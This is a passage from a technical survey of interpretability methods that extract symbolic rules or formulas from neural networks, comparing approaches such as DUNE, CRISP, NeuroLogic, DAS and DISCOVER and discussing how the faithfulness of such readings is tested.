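The researchers also tested channels one by one in selected cases. The group search found 66% of the agonists that this method found, and 97% of the strongest ones, with about 2% as many removals. The group search was much worse at finding channels whose removal corrects an error, and found 11 of 168 for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B.

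Two results suggest caution about the individual rules. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 114 channels had a good rule on new cases, but only 41 did when the researchers chose and scored the rules on all the cases. The set of new cases may have been unusually easy or too small for reliable scores. The number of channels with any rule also fell from 135 to 50 when the researchers replaced each activity with the observed value closest to the average, instead of an average for that position in the answer.

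MechaRule fits a rule learner twice, so it does not read rules directly from the network. Only the search in stage 3 tests the model's own parts. The final rules predict the effect of removing a channel, not when the channel is active. For example, a rule might be that removing a channel changes the answer when the sum is between 175 and 200. The channel could be equally active for sums outside that range, so the rule does not assign the channel a symbolic meaning.

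### DUNE: splitting one unit into several

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a polysemantic unit into subunits that respond to fewer unrelated things. The subunits' weighted sums always add up to the original unit's weighted sum, so the network's output does not change.

To decide how to divide a unit, the researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. For each input, they multiply every incoming weight by the activity it carries, which shows how much each connection contributed to the unit's total input. A clustering program groups inputs with similar contributions and chooses the number of groups. Each group becomes a subunit. If an incoming weight clearly matters more to some groups than to the rest, their subunits share it. Otherwise, all the subunits get an equal part.

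Suppose a unit responds to both cats and trucks. It has weights of 3 on "whiskers", 3 on "wheels" and 1 on "daylight", and a bias of −2. The example picture shows a cat, with activities of 1 for whiskers, 0 for wheels and 0.8 for daylight.

| | Whiskers | Wheels | Daylight | Bias | Sum for the cat picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1.8 |
| Cat subunit | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.4 |
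| Truck subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.6 |

The subunits' sums, 2.4 and −0.6, add up to 1.8. They have to be added before the activation function, because if each subunit had its own ReLU, the −0.6 would become 0 and the total would be 2.4.

The total stays the same however the weights are divided, so an exact match is no evidence that the subunits are meaningful. As a check, Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with random divisions, which produced much less coherent subunits.

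The main test used the last layer of DINOv2, an image network, with 768 units and about eight times as many subunits. Classification accuracy was 84.29%, which matches the original's 84.3% after rounding. The similarity score for the images that most strongly activate a unit rose from 36 to 65 out of 100.

The researchers also tested how well a single named concept could predict a unit's activity across many images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.10 for the original units to 0.34 for the subunits, the best result among the methods they compared. But that correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in activity, so the typical subunit is still far from being described by a single condition.

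Suppressing subunits can change what a network describes. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed subunits linked to an object, such as a cake, in LLaVA-OneVision, which writes captions for images. They then checked whether the caption still mentioned that object and the others. At the best setting, the share of target objects removed multiplied by the share of other objects kept was 0.39, as it would be if both shares were about 62%. DUNE did better than the alternatives, but its subunits did not isolate each object cleanly.

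### How well do DUNE's subunits match between runs?

Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE three times on the same trained network with the same data, and the subunits matched across runs with an average similarity of 91.7%. Archetypal SAE, a sparse autoencoder designed for stability, reached 86.9%. Sparse autoencoders train a separate network to find features. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the sparse autoencoders started from different random weights each time, while DUNE has no random starting weights. DUNE's subunits also had to match only other subunits of the same original unit.

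This test measures whether the clustering gives consistent results. It does not show whether the subunits would persist through further training or reappear in a network trained from a new random start.

### How the three methods compare

| | Combinatorial interpretability | MechaRule | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method uses | Weights | Changes in answers after removal | Weights and activities |
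| What carries the symbol | A code across several hidden units | One channel | Part of a unit |
| What it produces | A logical formula | A rule for when removal matters | Subunits without rules |
| Fits a rule learner | No | Yes, twice | No |
| Size of network | One hidden layer, up to 128 units | Language models with up to 7 billion parameters | DINOv2, and language models with up to 600 million parameters |

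Only combinatorial interpretability recovers logical rules from the weights, but only for small networks with known kinds of task. MechaRule applies to networks with billions of parameters because it examines one behaviour at a time rather than the whole computation, and it relies on RuleSHAP for the logic. DUNE keeps the original computation exactly, but someone still has to work out what each subunit responds to before writing a rule about it.

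Combining DUNE with the search for codes might bring us closer to reading rules directly from a network. Bağcı and colleagues split each unit separately and acknowledge that subunits from different units may represent the same concept. If so, a complete symbol would be a group of subunits spread across a layer, and a reader would have to find the whole group before stating its condition or predicting the effect of removing it.

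## Which readings still rely on a fitted substitute?

A method can work with a network's own hidden units and still train a second model to get its rules. MechaRule, for example, removes a language model's channels but uses a rule learner to get the logic. To judge how much of a reading comes from the network, it is more useful to check whether the method trains anything to imitate the network, and if so which part, than to rely on labels such as "direct" or "neuron-wise".

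### CRISP: one set of clauses for each unit

*CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the last hidden layer of an image classifier with logical clauses. The layer has 256 units, and CRISP trains a separate rule learner for each one to predict from the image whether that unit is on. Each rule learner is a Tsetlin machine, which builds 50 clauses by using "and" to join yes-or-no statements about brightness, such as "this pixel is above half of the maximum". Some clauses count as support for "on" and others as support for "off".

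The researchers tested two kinds of network with binary weights. The fully binary network also has on-or-off hidden units, while the partly binary one uses ReLU between its hidden layers. The output layer of the fully binary network uses only the sign of each of the 256 units' activities, so treating these units as on or off loses no information.

The table shows how often the clauses gave the same on-or-off value as the unit on test images, averaged over all 256 units.

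| Dataset | Partly binary network | Fully binary network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 67.8% | 73.1% |

Always guessing each unit's more common value would score between about 61% and 74%, depending on the dataset. The clauses for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST do clearly better, but those for the fully binary SVHN network do barely better.

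Chan and colleagues then fed the rebuilt activities into the output layer of the fully binary network and measured how many test images it classified correctly.

| Dataset | Original activities | Rounded to on or off | Rebuilt from clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98% | 98.98% | 84.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.83% | 87.83% | 78.41% |
| KMNIST | 96.93% | 96.93% | 58.80% |

Rounding does not lower accuracy, so the entire drop comes from the clauses. On average, they give the wrong value for about 40 of the 256 units on an MNIST image and about 67 on a KMNIST image. Each wrong unit shifts the class scores by a fixed amount, and enough of these shifts change the predicted class.

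CRISP preserves a unit's identity only as a label, in that the same set of clauses always belongs to the same unit. The clauses replace the unit's computation, including all the filters and weights between the pixels and the unit. They are not a symbolic equivalent of the unit either, because a condition that is wrong on one image in six cannot stand in for the unit's activity. Chan and colleagues call the clauses a surrogate and do not claim that CRISP makes the whole network transparent.

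They also mapped the pixels in the clauses. For a picture of a T-shirt, the clauses that require bright pixels concentrate on the shirt. For a "0", the clauses that require dark pixels cover the hole in the middle as well as the background. The researchers attribute these sensible-looking maps to the training of the clauses, which keeps the pixels that help to predict a unit. The maps therefore show which pixels are useful to the rule learner, and the network might use others.

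The scores also depend on how the researchers code the pixels. The first table uses an eight-bit thermometer code. In a separate comparison on SVHN, codes with one to four bits scored between 80.0% and 87.5%, and a one-bit code did best. On CIFAR-10, all the shorter codes scored above 91%, about 20 percentage points more than the eight-bit code, and the paper does not explain the difference. Each result comes from a single training run, because one set of 256 machines for CIFAR-10 takes more than 24 hours to train.

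### ECLAIRE and rules between layers

Layer-by-layer methods such as DeepRED and ECLAIRE also fit rules to hidden units, but they have to combine the rules from different layers. DeepRED does this by substitution, which can multiply the number of rules at every layer.

ECLAIRE avoids this by predicting all the conditions of a hidden-layer rule together. It marks each training sample by whether they all hold, then fits one set of input rules to those marks. If one hidden-layer rule needs 20 input rules and another needs 30, the result has 50 rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that ECLAIRE's running time grows only polynomially with the number of samples and the width of the layers, provided the rule-fitting program is fast enough. The running time of DeepRED and a related method, REM-D, can grow exponentially.

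ECLAIRE saves this time by replacing DeepRED's substitution with another fit. The substitution is an exact logical step between fitted rules, so more of ECLAIRE's description is fitted.

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own on MAGIC, a set of 19,020 simulated telescope records. The task is to distinguish gamma rays from background particles using ten measurements.

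| Method | Average number of rules | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| REM-D | 3,617 | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, larger rule set | 44 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, smaller rule set | 24 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

DeepRED's average rule count is misleading. The standard deviation across five splits of the data is 9,799 rules, which is possible only if one split produced more than three-quarters of all the rules.

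The fidelity figures are not directly comparable. Gamal El-Din and colleagues took the first three rows from the original ECLAIRE paper and measured their own rules against a different network. In the version shown here, they trained a smaller network to imitate an ordinary ReLU network, then extracted rules from the smaller one. The 94.6% fidelity to the imitation does not measure how well the rules match the ReLU network.

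Part of Bern2Edge is nevertheless a direct reading. Its networks use curved activation functions whose shape training can adjust. The program calculates from each curve's formula where the curve turns or changes its bend. These points, together with an evenly spaced grid, divide the range of the unit's weighted sum into bands. Each condition in a rule requires the weighted sum of a first-layer unit to lie within one band. The sum uses the unit's own weights, although the program keeps only the three largest in the MAGIC test. The program uses the training data to choose the bands and assign a class to each rule. A small fitted decision tree handles the cases that no rule covers.

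### NeuroLogic: conditions on units, rules from data

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid joining layers by working with one layer at a time. They describe their method, NeuroLogic, as extracting rules "directly" from deep networks. For each class, it looks for units that are more active on members of that class than on other inputs. It gives each possible threshold t a purity score:

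purity = (share of the class with activity of at least t) + (share of other inputs with activity below t)

If a unit reaches its threshold on 90% of sad messages and stays below it on 80% of the others, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A unit that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and one whose threshold every input exceeds has a purity of 1. The program finds the best threshold for each unit, keeps the units with the highest purity, and turns each into a true-or-false condition, such as "unit 12 is at least 0.4".

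NeuroLogic then records which combinations of these conditions occur within each class. Listing every combination would give long rules, so the program uses a decision tree to find a shorter set.

These conditions still refer to hidden units. For data in tables, Geng and colleagues fit further decision trees that predict each condition from the input features. For text, they hide a word and check whether a condition changes from true to false. This intervention needs no fitted model, but it can only find links to the words and sentence positions they chose to test.

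NeuroLogic takes the activities from the network and fits the thresholds, the choice of units and the rules. It does not use the weights that lead from the chosen layer to the output, so its rules do not show how the network combines the units. An earlier tool, Prophecy, also learns rules over the on-or-off patterns of units, but then tries to prove them.

On MAGIC, NeuroLogic produced six rules with 84.6% accuracy and 90.8% fidelity. ECLAIRE had the same accuracy with 392 rules and 87.4% fidelity. Its fidelity was two percentage points higher in the Bern2Edge comparison, so small differences between papers mean little. CGXPLAIN, another surrogate method, had slightly higher fidelity than NeuroLogic, at 91.5%. A decision-tree program that used no hidden units had 85.4% fidelity, so using the hidden units improved fidelity by two to six points.

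Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to an existing version of DistilBERT, a six-layer language model with 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to recognise four emotions in Twitter posts. Rules from the first layer classified 38.9% of posts correctly, those from the third layer 62.8%, and those from the last layer 80.58%. The network itself scored 80.59%. With these accuracies, the last-layer rules and the network could still disagree on up to 39% of posts. Such rules are also easiest to find in the last layer, because its activities feed the final classification.

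Translating the rules into words was harder. The strongest rule for sadness depended on words such as "the" and "of" in the first layer, and on "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last. Geng and colleagues used the resulting words to detect sad posts and measured an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are sad with the share of sad posts flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Readers can understand the words, but the words probably capture much less than the rules over hidden units.

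### Numbers stored in directions

A symbol can also correspond to a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many units' activities. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for such symbols in networks that had to count. Each network read 1 to 20 items, then a signal, and had to produce the same number of responses. The training data had no labels for the numbers.

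The researchers started from a simple program that could solve the task. Its variable Count rises by one with each item and falls by one with each response, and its variable Phase records whether the signal has appeared. The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether the network stores these variables.

DAS multiplies the hidden state h, the list of all the units' activities, by a matrix Q that rotates it into new coordinates. Some of the new coordinates should hold Count, others Phase, and the rest everything else. To test Count, the researchers take it from one hidden state (the source) and put it into another (the target):

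new h = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q × target h + D × Q × source h]

The matrix D selects the coordinates for Count. Suppose a network has two units, and Count is 0.6 times the first unit's activity plus 0.8 times the second unit's. A second coordinate, "Other", is −0.8 times the first unit's activity plus 0.6 times the second unit's.

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 |
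| Source | 1.4 | 5.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Target with the source's Count | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5 | 1 |

The swap changes both units but leaves Other unchanged. Copying only unit 1 from the source would give a Count of 3.24 and change Other to 0.68, so neither unit stores the number by itself. If the network uses Count in this way, it should now give five responses after being shown three items.

Training adjusts Q until the swaps produce the responses the program predicts. DAS therefore fits a translation between the activities and the program's variables, not a replacement for the network, which continues with its own weights after each swap. The researchers supply the program and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.

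Grant and colleagues found that recurrent networks can keep a single count that rises and then falls. This count behaves partly like a continuous quantity rather than a set of separate numbers. Shallow transformers instead recomputed the count from the earlier items at each step. Both types of network reached over 99% accuracy before the analysis, so rules based only on inputs and outputs could have missed this difference.

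The match between program and network was very close in some cases, approximate in others, and absent in the rest. Small changes to the task could greatly affect how well they matched. To handle the failures, the researchers also allowed linear translations that stretch the coordinates as well as rotate them. These find variables that a rotation would miss, but a wider choice of translations also makes a match easier to find, so testing the swaps on new cases becomes more important. Even a perfect match does not identify a unique program, because infinitely many programs would respond to the swaps in the same way.

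### A formula for whole vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fit a formula to the complete list of activities, or vector, that a network uses to represent an input. Their method, DISCOVER, treats the input as a set of fillers, such as words or letters, in particular roles, such as "first" or "subject". Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The formula is

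vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, not the "and" of Łukasiewicz logic. It multiplies every number in f by every number in r. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, W and b change nothing, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair "CA" then becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).

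The researchers choose the set of roles, and training adjusts f, r, W and b to bring the formula's vectors close to the network's. They then substitute the formula's vectors for the network's own and check whether the remaining layers still give the right answer. This resembles CRISP's test with the output layer, but the results are much better. In ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the formula preserved at least 99.98% of the answers when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends. It did poorly when they gave only the position from the left. A scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters also did worse than the 21 two-ended positions, so having more adjustable values does not alone explain the success.

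McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, Python code and three kinds of sentence transformation. The formula, with roles designed for each task, kept accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

They also edited the model's real vectors. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they subtracted the part for "polite" describing the object and added the part for "polite" describing the subject. The model then continued as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, 90.3% worked on average. DISCOVER is trained to match vectors and not on edits, so this is a more independent test than the swaps in DAS, which is trained to make swaps work.

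Each edit changes every number in a vector by a precise amount. McCoy and colleagues conclude that studying single units will not help if a network stores information in directions that do not line up with the units.

The formula may still contain more structure than the network. Suppose a network records only each letter's position from the left. A formula with positions from both ends could still match it perfectly, because training could make the position from the right irrelevant. A good match therefore shows that the formula captures the information in the network's vectors, but not that the network has all the distinctions in the formula. To find out, the researchers would have to remove parts of the formula until the match got worse. They leave this for later because they want to know whether networks have this general kind of structure, not exactly which version.

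In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model assigns to the full stop. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder recovered 71% exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones. They infer that the model has an imperfect version of the symbolic structure and that DISCOVER corrects the imperfections. This is plausible, but someone who relied on the fitted formula would expect far fewer decoding errors than the real vectors cause.

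DISCOVER also does not explain how the network produces these vectors. The researchers do not claim that any of the networks actually calculates a tensor product.

### The case for and against surrogates

The strongest argument for surrogates is that they work on larger networks. Adler and colleagues could read formulas from the signs of weights in networks with one hidden layer and up to 128 hidden units. NeuroLogic produced rules for a model with 66 million parameters, and DISCOVER produced formulas for one with about 20 billion.

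Surrogates also let people choose the terms used to describe a unit. A direct reading of a unit deep in a network refers to the units that feed it, which usually have no names. CRISP can describe such a unit in terms of pixels, and NeuroLogic can describe it in terms of words. Chan and colleagues add that their clauses stay fixed after training, so an auditor can examine the same clauses across many images instead of getting a new explanation for each prediction.

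The main argument against surrogates is that their errors may have nothing to do with the network's mechanism. When Chan and colleagues changed only how the pixels were coded, fidelity on SVHN varied by more than seven percentage points. The clauses had to predict the same unit values each time, so the difference came from the rule learner and the information it received. Errors in a direct reading are easier to trace. If the N-of-M algorithm goes wrong because it averages several weights, comparing its rules with the original weights shows which input combinations it gets wrong.

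A surrogate's successes can also mislead. The rule "if A, then Z" matched unit Z on every case in one sample but failed on other inputs. An engineer who used such a rule to correct a network could change the wrong thing.

This argument is weaker when researchers test the fitted part inside the network. For CRISP on KMNIST, the output layer's accuracy falls to 58.8%, a problem that the 73.7% fidelity figure alone might not reveal. The swaps and edits by Grant and colleagues and by McCoy and colleagues are stronger tests because they change one variable at a time and compare the network's response with a prediction. ECLAIRE's MAGIC figures measure only how often the final answers agree, which is much weaker evidence about the hidden layers. A surrogate is a reasonable source of hypotheses about a large network, but it needs a test inside the network before anyone treats it as a description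 of the mechanism.

| Method | What the method fits | What it takes from the network |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP | Clauses that predict each hidden unit from pixels | On-or-off values of the last hidden layer |
| DeepRED and ECLAIRE | Trees or rules between layers | Activities of the hidden layers |
| Bern2Edge | The rule set, a fallback tree and, in one version, a smaller network | Bands based on first-layer weights and activation curves |
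| NeuroLogic | Thresholds, choice of units, rules and, for data in tables, links to the inputs | Activities of one layer and, for text, the effect of hiding words |
| MechaRule | Rules for success and for the effect of removing a channel | Changes in answers after removal |
| DAS, as used by Grant and colleagues | A translation between activities and a program's variables | Hidden states and responses to swaps |
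| DISCOVER, from McCoy and colleagues | A formula for the network's vectors | The vectors and responses to edits |

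## How is the faithfulness of a reading measured?

A surrogate and a direct reading can both misdescribe a network, so each needs testing against the network. The easiest test compares the rules' outputs with the network's on a sample of cases. Harder tests cover every possible input, compare each hidden unit with the condition the reading gives for it, or check whether the rules still predict the output when someone forces a unit on or off.

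### Four tests

In the formulas below, N(x) is the network's output for input x, and R(x) is the output of the rules. For hidden unit j, hⱼ(x) is the unit's activity rounded to 0 or 1, and cⱼ(x) is 1 if the condition assigned to the unit is true and 0 if it is false.

| Test | Formula |
|---|---|
| Output agreement on a sample S (fidelity) | Share of x in S with R(x) = N(x) |
| Output agreement on every input | R(x) = N(x) for every possible x |
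| Unit-by-unit agreement | For each unit j, share of x with cⱼ(x) = hⱼ(x) |
| Agreement under intervention | Share of pairs (x, i) with R(x, i) = N(x, i) |

In the last row, i is an intervention such as "force unit 1 off". The tester holds unit 1's activity at 0 in the network, sets its condition to "false" in the rules, and compares the two outputs.

A tiny network with step activations shows how a reading can pass one test and fail a harder one. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true:

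- unit 1 is on if A + B > 0.5
- unit 2 is on if A + B > 1.5
- the output is on if unit 1 − unit 2 > 0.5

The table scores four readings of this network. The sample leaves out the case in which A and B are both true.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Sample | All inputs | Hidden units | Forced units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | No reading | A or B | 100% | 75% | – | – |
| A and not B | B and not A | Unit 1 or unit 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
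| A or B | A and B | Exactly one of units 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| A or B | A and B | Unit 1 and not unit 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"A and not B, or B and not A" is a correct formula for XOR, but this network computes XOR another way. The error in "exactly one of units 1 and 2" is harder to catch. That rule differs from "unit 1 and not unit 2" only when unit 2 is on by itself, which no input can cause. If unit 1 is forced off while A and B are both true, the network's output is off, but it would be on if the "exactly one" rule were right.

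The tests get stronger in this order only if they cover the same inputs. Comparing hidden units on a small sample can miss an error that an exhaustive check of the outputs would find. An intervention test can also miss errors inside the network if it compares only final outputs, as the widely used interchange intervention accuracy does. This score is the share of swaps between two inputs, like those Grant and colleagues made, after which the rules and the network give the same output. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that intermediate steps may be wrong even when this score is perfect.

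### What output tests miss

The rule "at least 2 of A, C, F" fits unit Z exactly. If Z's four small weights, those on B, D, E and G, are raised from 1.1 to 1.3, then any one of A, C, F together with all of B, D, E, G reaches 11.3, which is above the threshold of 10.9 and switches the unit on. The rule is now wrong on three of the 128 input combinations, so its fidelity is 97.7%, even though it lacks a whole clause, "or at least 1 of A, C, F and all of B, D, E, G".

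A tester who draws cases at random needs 127 draws for a 95% chance of meeting at least one of the three failures, while checking the complete list takes 128. The error can be much rarer in real data. For example, if the inputs are independent, each heavy input is true half the time, and each light input is true 10% of the time, the rule fails about once in 26,700 cases, and its expected fidelity is 99.996%.

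It takes about 3/p random tests to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects a share p of cases. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this kind of relationship on transformers of increasing size, finding that the number of tests needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

Some researchers correct fidelity for chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for rules that describe networks trained on data in tables, uses Cohen's kappa:

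κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement with κ exposes rules that score well only because one answer is common. A rule that always predicts "off" matches an output unit of a digit classifier about 90% of the time, but its κ is 0. The correction doesn't help with the altered Z, where the incomplete rule has a κ of 0.95 over all 128 inputs, well above the 0.8 that the study requires.

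Checking every input is practical for Z but not for the promoter network, because its input of 57 DNA bases allows about 2 × 10³⁴ sequences. According to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), a rule either holds for every input or fails for at least one, and only a formal proof can establish which for a network of that size.

Even complete agreement on outputs may not reveal the mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain, both made of noisy units, that respond to each input with exactly the same probabilities two steps later, so no number of trials that record only this response can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

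Networks trained on the same task can also differ internally. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer, requiring swaps to succeed more than 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

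### How errors add up across units

Small errors in the readings of individual units can make the reading of a whole layer unreliable. If ten units each match their conditions on 99% of inputs, and their errors are independent, all ten match on 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of inputs. With 100 units, all of them match on about 37%. These percentages are higher when the errors fall on the same inputs, so a paper needs to report how often all the units match at once as well as the average match rate per unit.

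Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore separate two ways of testing a layer's rules. A single-step test applies the rules to the network's real activities in the layer below. A cumulative test starts from the input and uses only rules all the way up:

single step: rules for layer k, applied to the network's layer k − 1, give the network's layer k

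cumulative: rules for layers 1 to k, applied to the input, give the network's layer k

Each test has a counterpart that puts the rules' result back into the network and checks whether the final output changes. Passing the single-step test at every layer doesn't guarantee a good cumulative score, and any guarantee it does give becomes useless with enough layers.

Palumbo and colleagues applied these tests to a small transformer that judges whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer is right 99.76% of the time. In their reading, the first block sorts the input into clauses. In the second block, 34 hidden units each check whether the formula holds under certain combinations of truth values, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these units is on.

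They compared two descriptions of the 34 units. The simpler one gives each unit a list of combinations joined by "or". The other uses a decision tree fitted to each unit. The table shows upper limits on the error rates at 95% confidence.

| Description of the 34 units | Final answer differs from the network's | On-or-off pattern of the 34 units is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lists joined by "or" | 0.3% | 31% |
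| Decision trees | 1.3% | 18% |

Someone who compared only outputs would choose the lists, even though they describe the hidden layer less accurately. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 1.1% per unit would make the whole pattern wrong 31% of the time. A misread unit often leaves the final answer unchanged, probably because one active unit is enough for "satisfiable".

Another problem arose when the researchers put the rules' results back into the network. They counted a unit as on if its activity was above 0.5, but had to set active units to 2 to get reliable answers. Without this boost, using the rule lists changed up to 13.5% of answers, because the on/off labels left out information that the next layer depended on.

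### Choosing what to force, and how hard

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes agreement under intervention as an average:

F = 1 − E[d(N(x, i), R(x, i))]

Here d is 0 if the two outputs agree and 1 if they differ. The average covers inputs x and interventions i, each drawn from a stated distribution, and the score can change greatly with the choice of distributions. In one test, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 hidden units to 256, then replaced some units' activities with those from other images, making the same swaps in the original and reduced networks. The best reduced network agreed with the original on 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

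The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 hidden units in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activities with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activities were nearly the same for every question. The zero test shows that the model needs these units, but not that they carry information about a particular city. To test a condition such as "the question is about France", a researcher should switch the unit between values it takes when the condition is true and when it is false.

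Units that the rules leave out need testing too. Méloux and colleagues compared more than 30 measures of validity on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a logic circuit and a computer chip. They also built six pairs of explanations, each with one valid version and one subtly broken one. Only their own measure, causal abstraction error, which involves disturbing the parts an explanation treats as irrelevant as well as the parts it names, detected the fault in all six pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy detected it in two. The researchers designed both the measure and the pairs, so independent tests would be valuable, but the altered Z shows why their approach makes sense. The rule "at least 2 of A, C, F" implies that B, D, E and G make no difference. Switching only A, C and F may never expose the missing clause, but forcing B, D, E and G on exposes it as soon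 as exactly one of A, C and F is true.

### Zhou's dilemma

Fidelity and accuracy can conflict, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. Correcting a network's mistake makes the rules more accurate but lowers their fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity, such as the MONK-3 formula, copy every mistake and so are exactly as accurate as their network. Rules that are three percentage points more accurate than their network must disagree with it on at least 3% of cases.

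Zhou lists Towell and Shavlik's N-of-M work among the studies whose rules did better on new cases than the networks they came from, although the difference in the promoter experiment was not significant. The N-of-M rules also repeated few of their networks' mistakes. This helps a biologist who wants good rules for finding promoters, but it makes the rules a worse explanation of how the network finds promoters, because they leave out whatever causes the network's errors.

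Zhou resolves the dilemma between fidelity and accuracy by separating two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for accurate, readable rules, which don't need to match the network. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to explain a network. Accuracy is irrelevant to that goal, and rules that outperform the network are undesirable because they don't match its behavior.

An overall fidelity score is weak evidence for an explanation. Two unrelated yes-or-no classifiers that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of cases because both are usually right. An explanation is much less likely to match the network's mistakes by chance.

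### When several readings pass

Incompatible readings can pass the same test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense under the tests researchers normally use.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to search in two directions:

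- **From network to logic.** They removed units and links in every possible combination and kept each remaining part, or circuit, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to assign logic gates to its units that fitted their activities.
- **From logic to network.** They took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for the intermediate steps, accepting only matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

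The search from the network found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total. The search from the formulas found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

A similar network shows where the extra readings come from. One unit's activity was highest when both inputs were false, lower when one was true, and lowest when both were true. The unit means "not both" if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is −0.003, and "neither" if it is 0.321. In some readings, two other units always had opposite values, so two of their four combinations never occurred, and so four different gates fitted the output unit equally well.

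Larger networks had more readings. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from the network and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for a formula. These counts are too low, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

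The researchers consider several replies:

- **Uniqueness may not matter.** An explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough.
- **The simplest explanation could win.** In their experiments, simplicity did not single one out, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.
- **Stricter tests could help.** A researcher could have to show that the units an explanation omits really have no effect, or combine several kinds of evidence.
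- **Uniqueness may be unattainable.** Physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities and make the same predictions.
- **Large models may be different.** The researchers accept that they might be, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

Stricter tests would probably reject many of the 45,500 readings, because a circuit that works when cut out of a network may not be the part that the complete network relies on. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remain even after selection for both faithfulness and minimal size. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

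Direct readings of step units have an advantage here. The activation function fixes the cut-off, so nobody can move it to change "not both" into "neither". A tester can also set a unit's incoming values to every combination, including those that never occur naturally. Any two rules that match the unit on all of them are logically equivalent, so an interpreter can choose how to word a rule and which units to describe together, but not what each unit computes.

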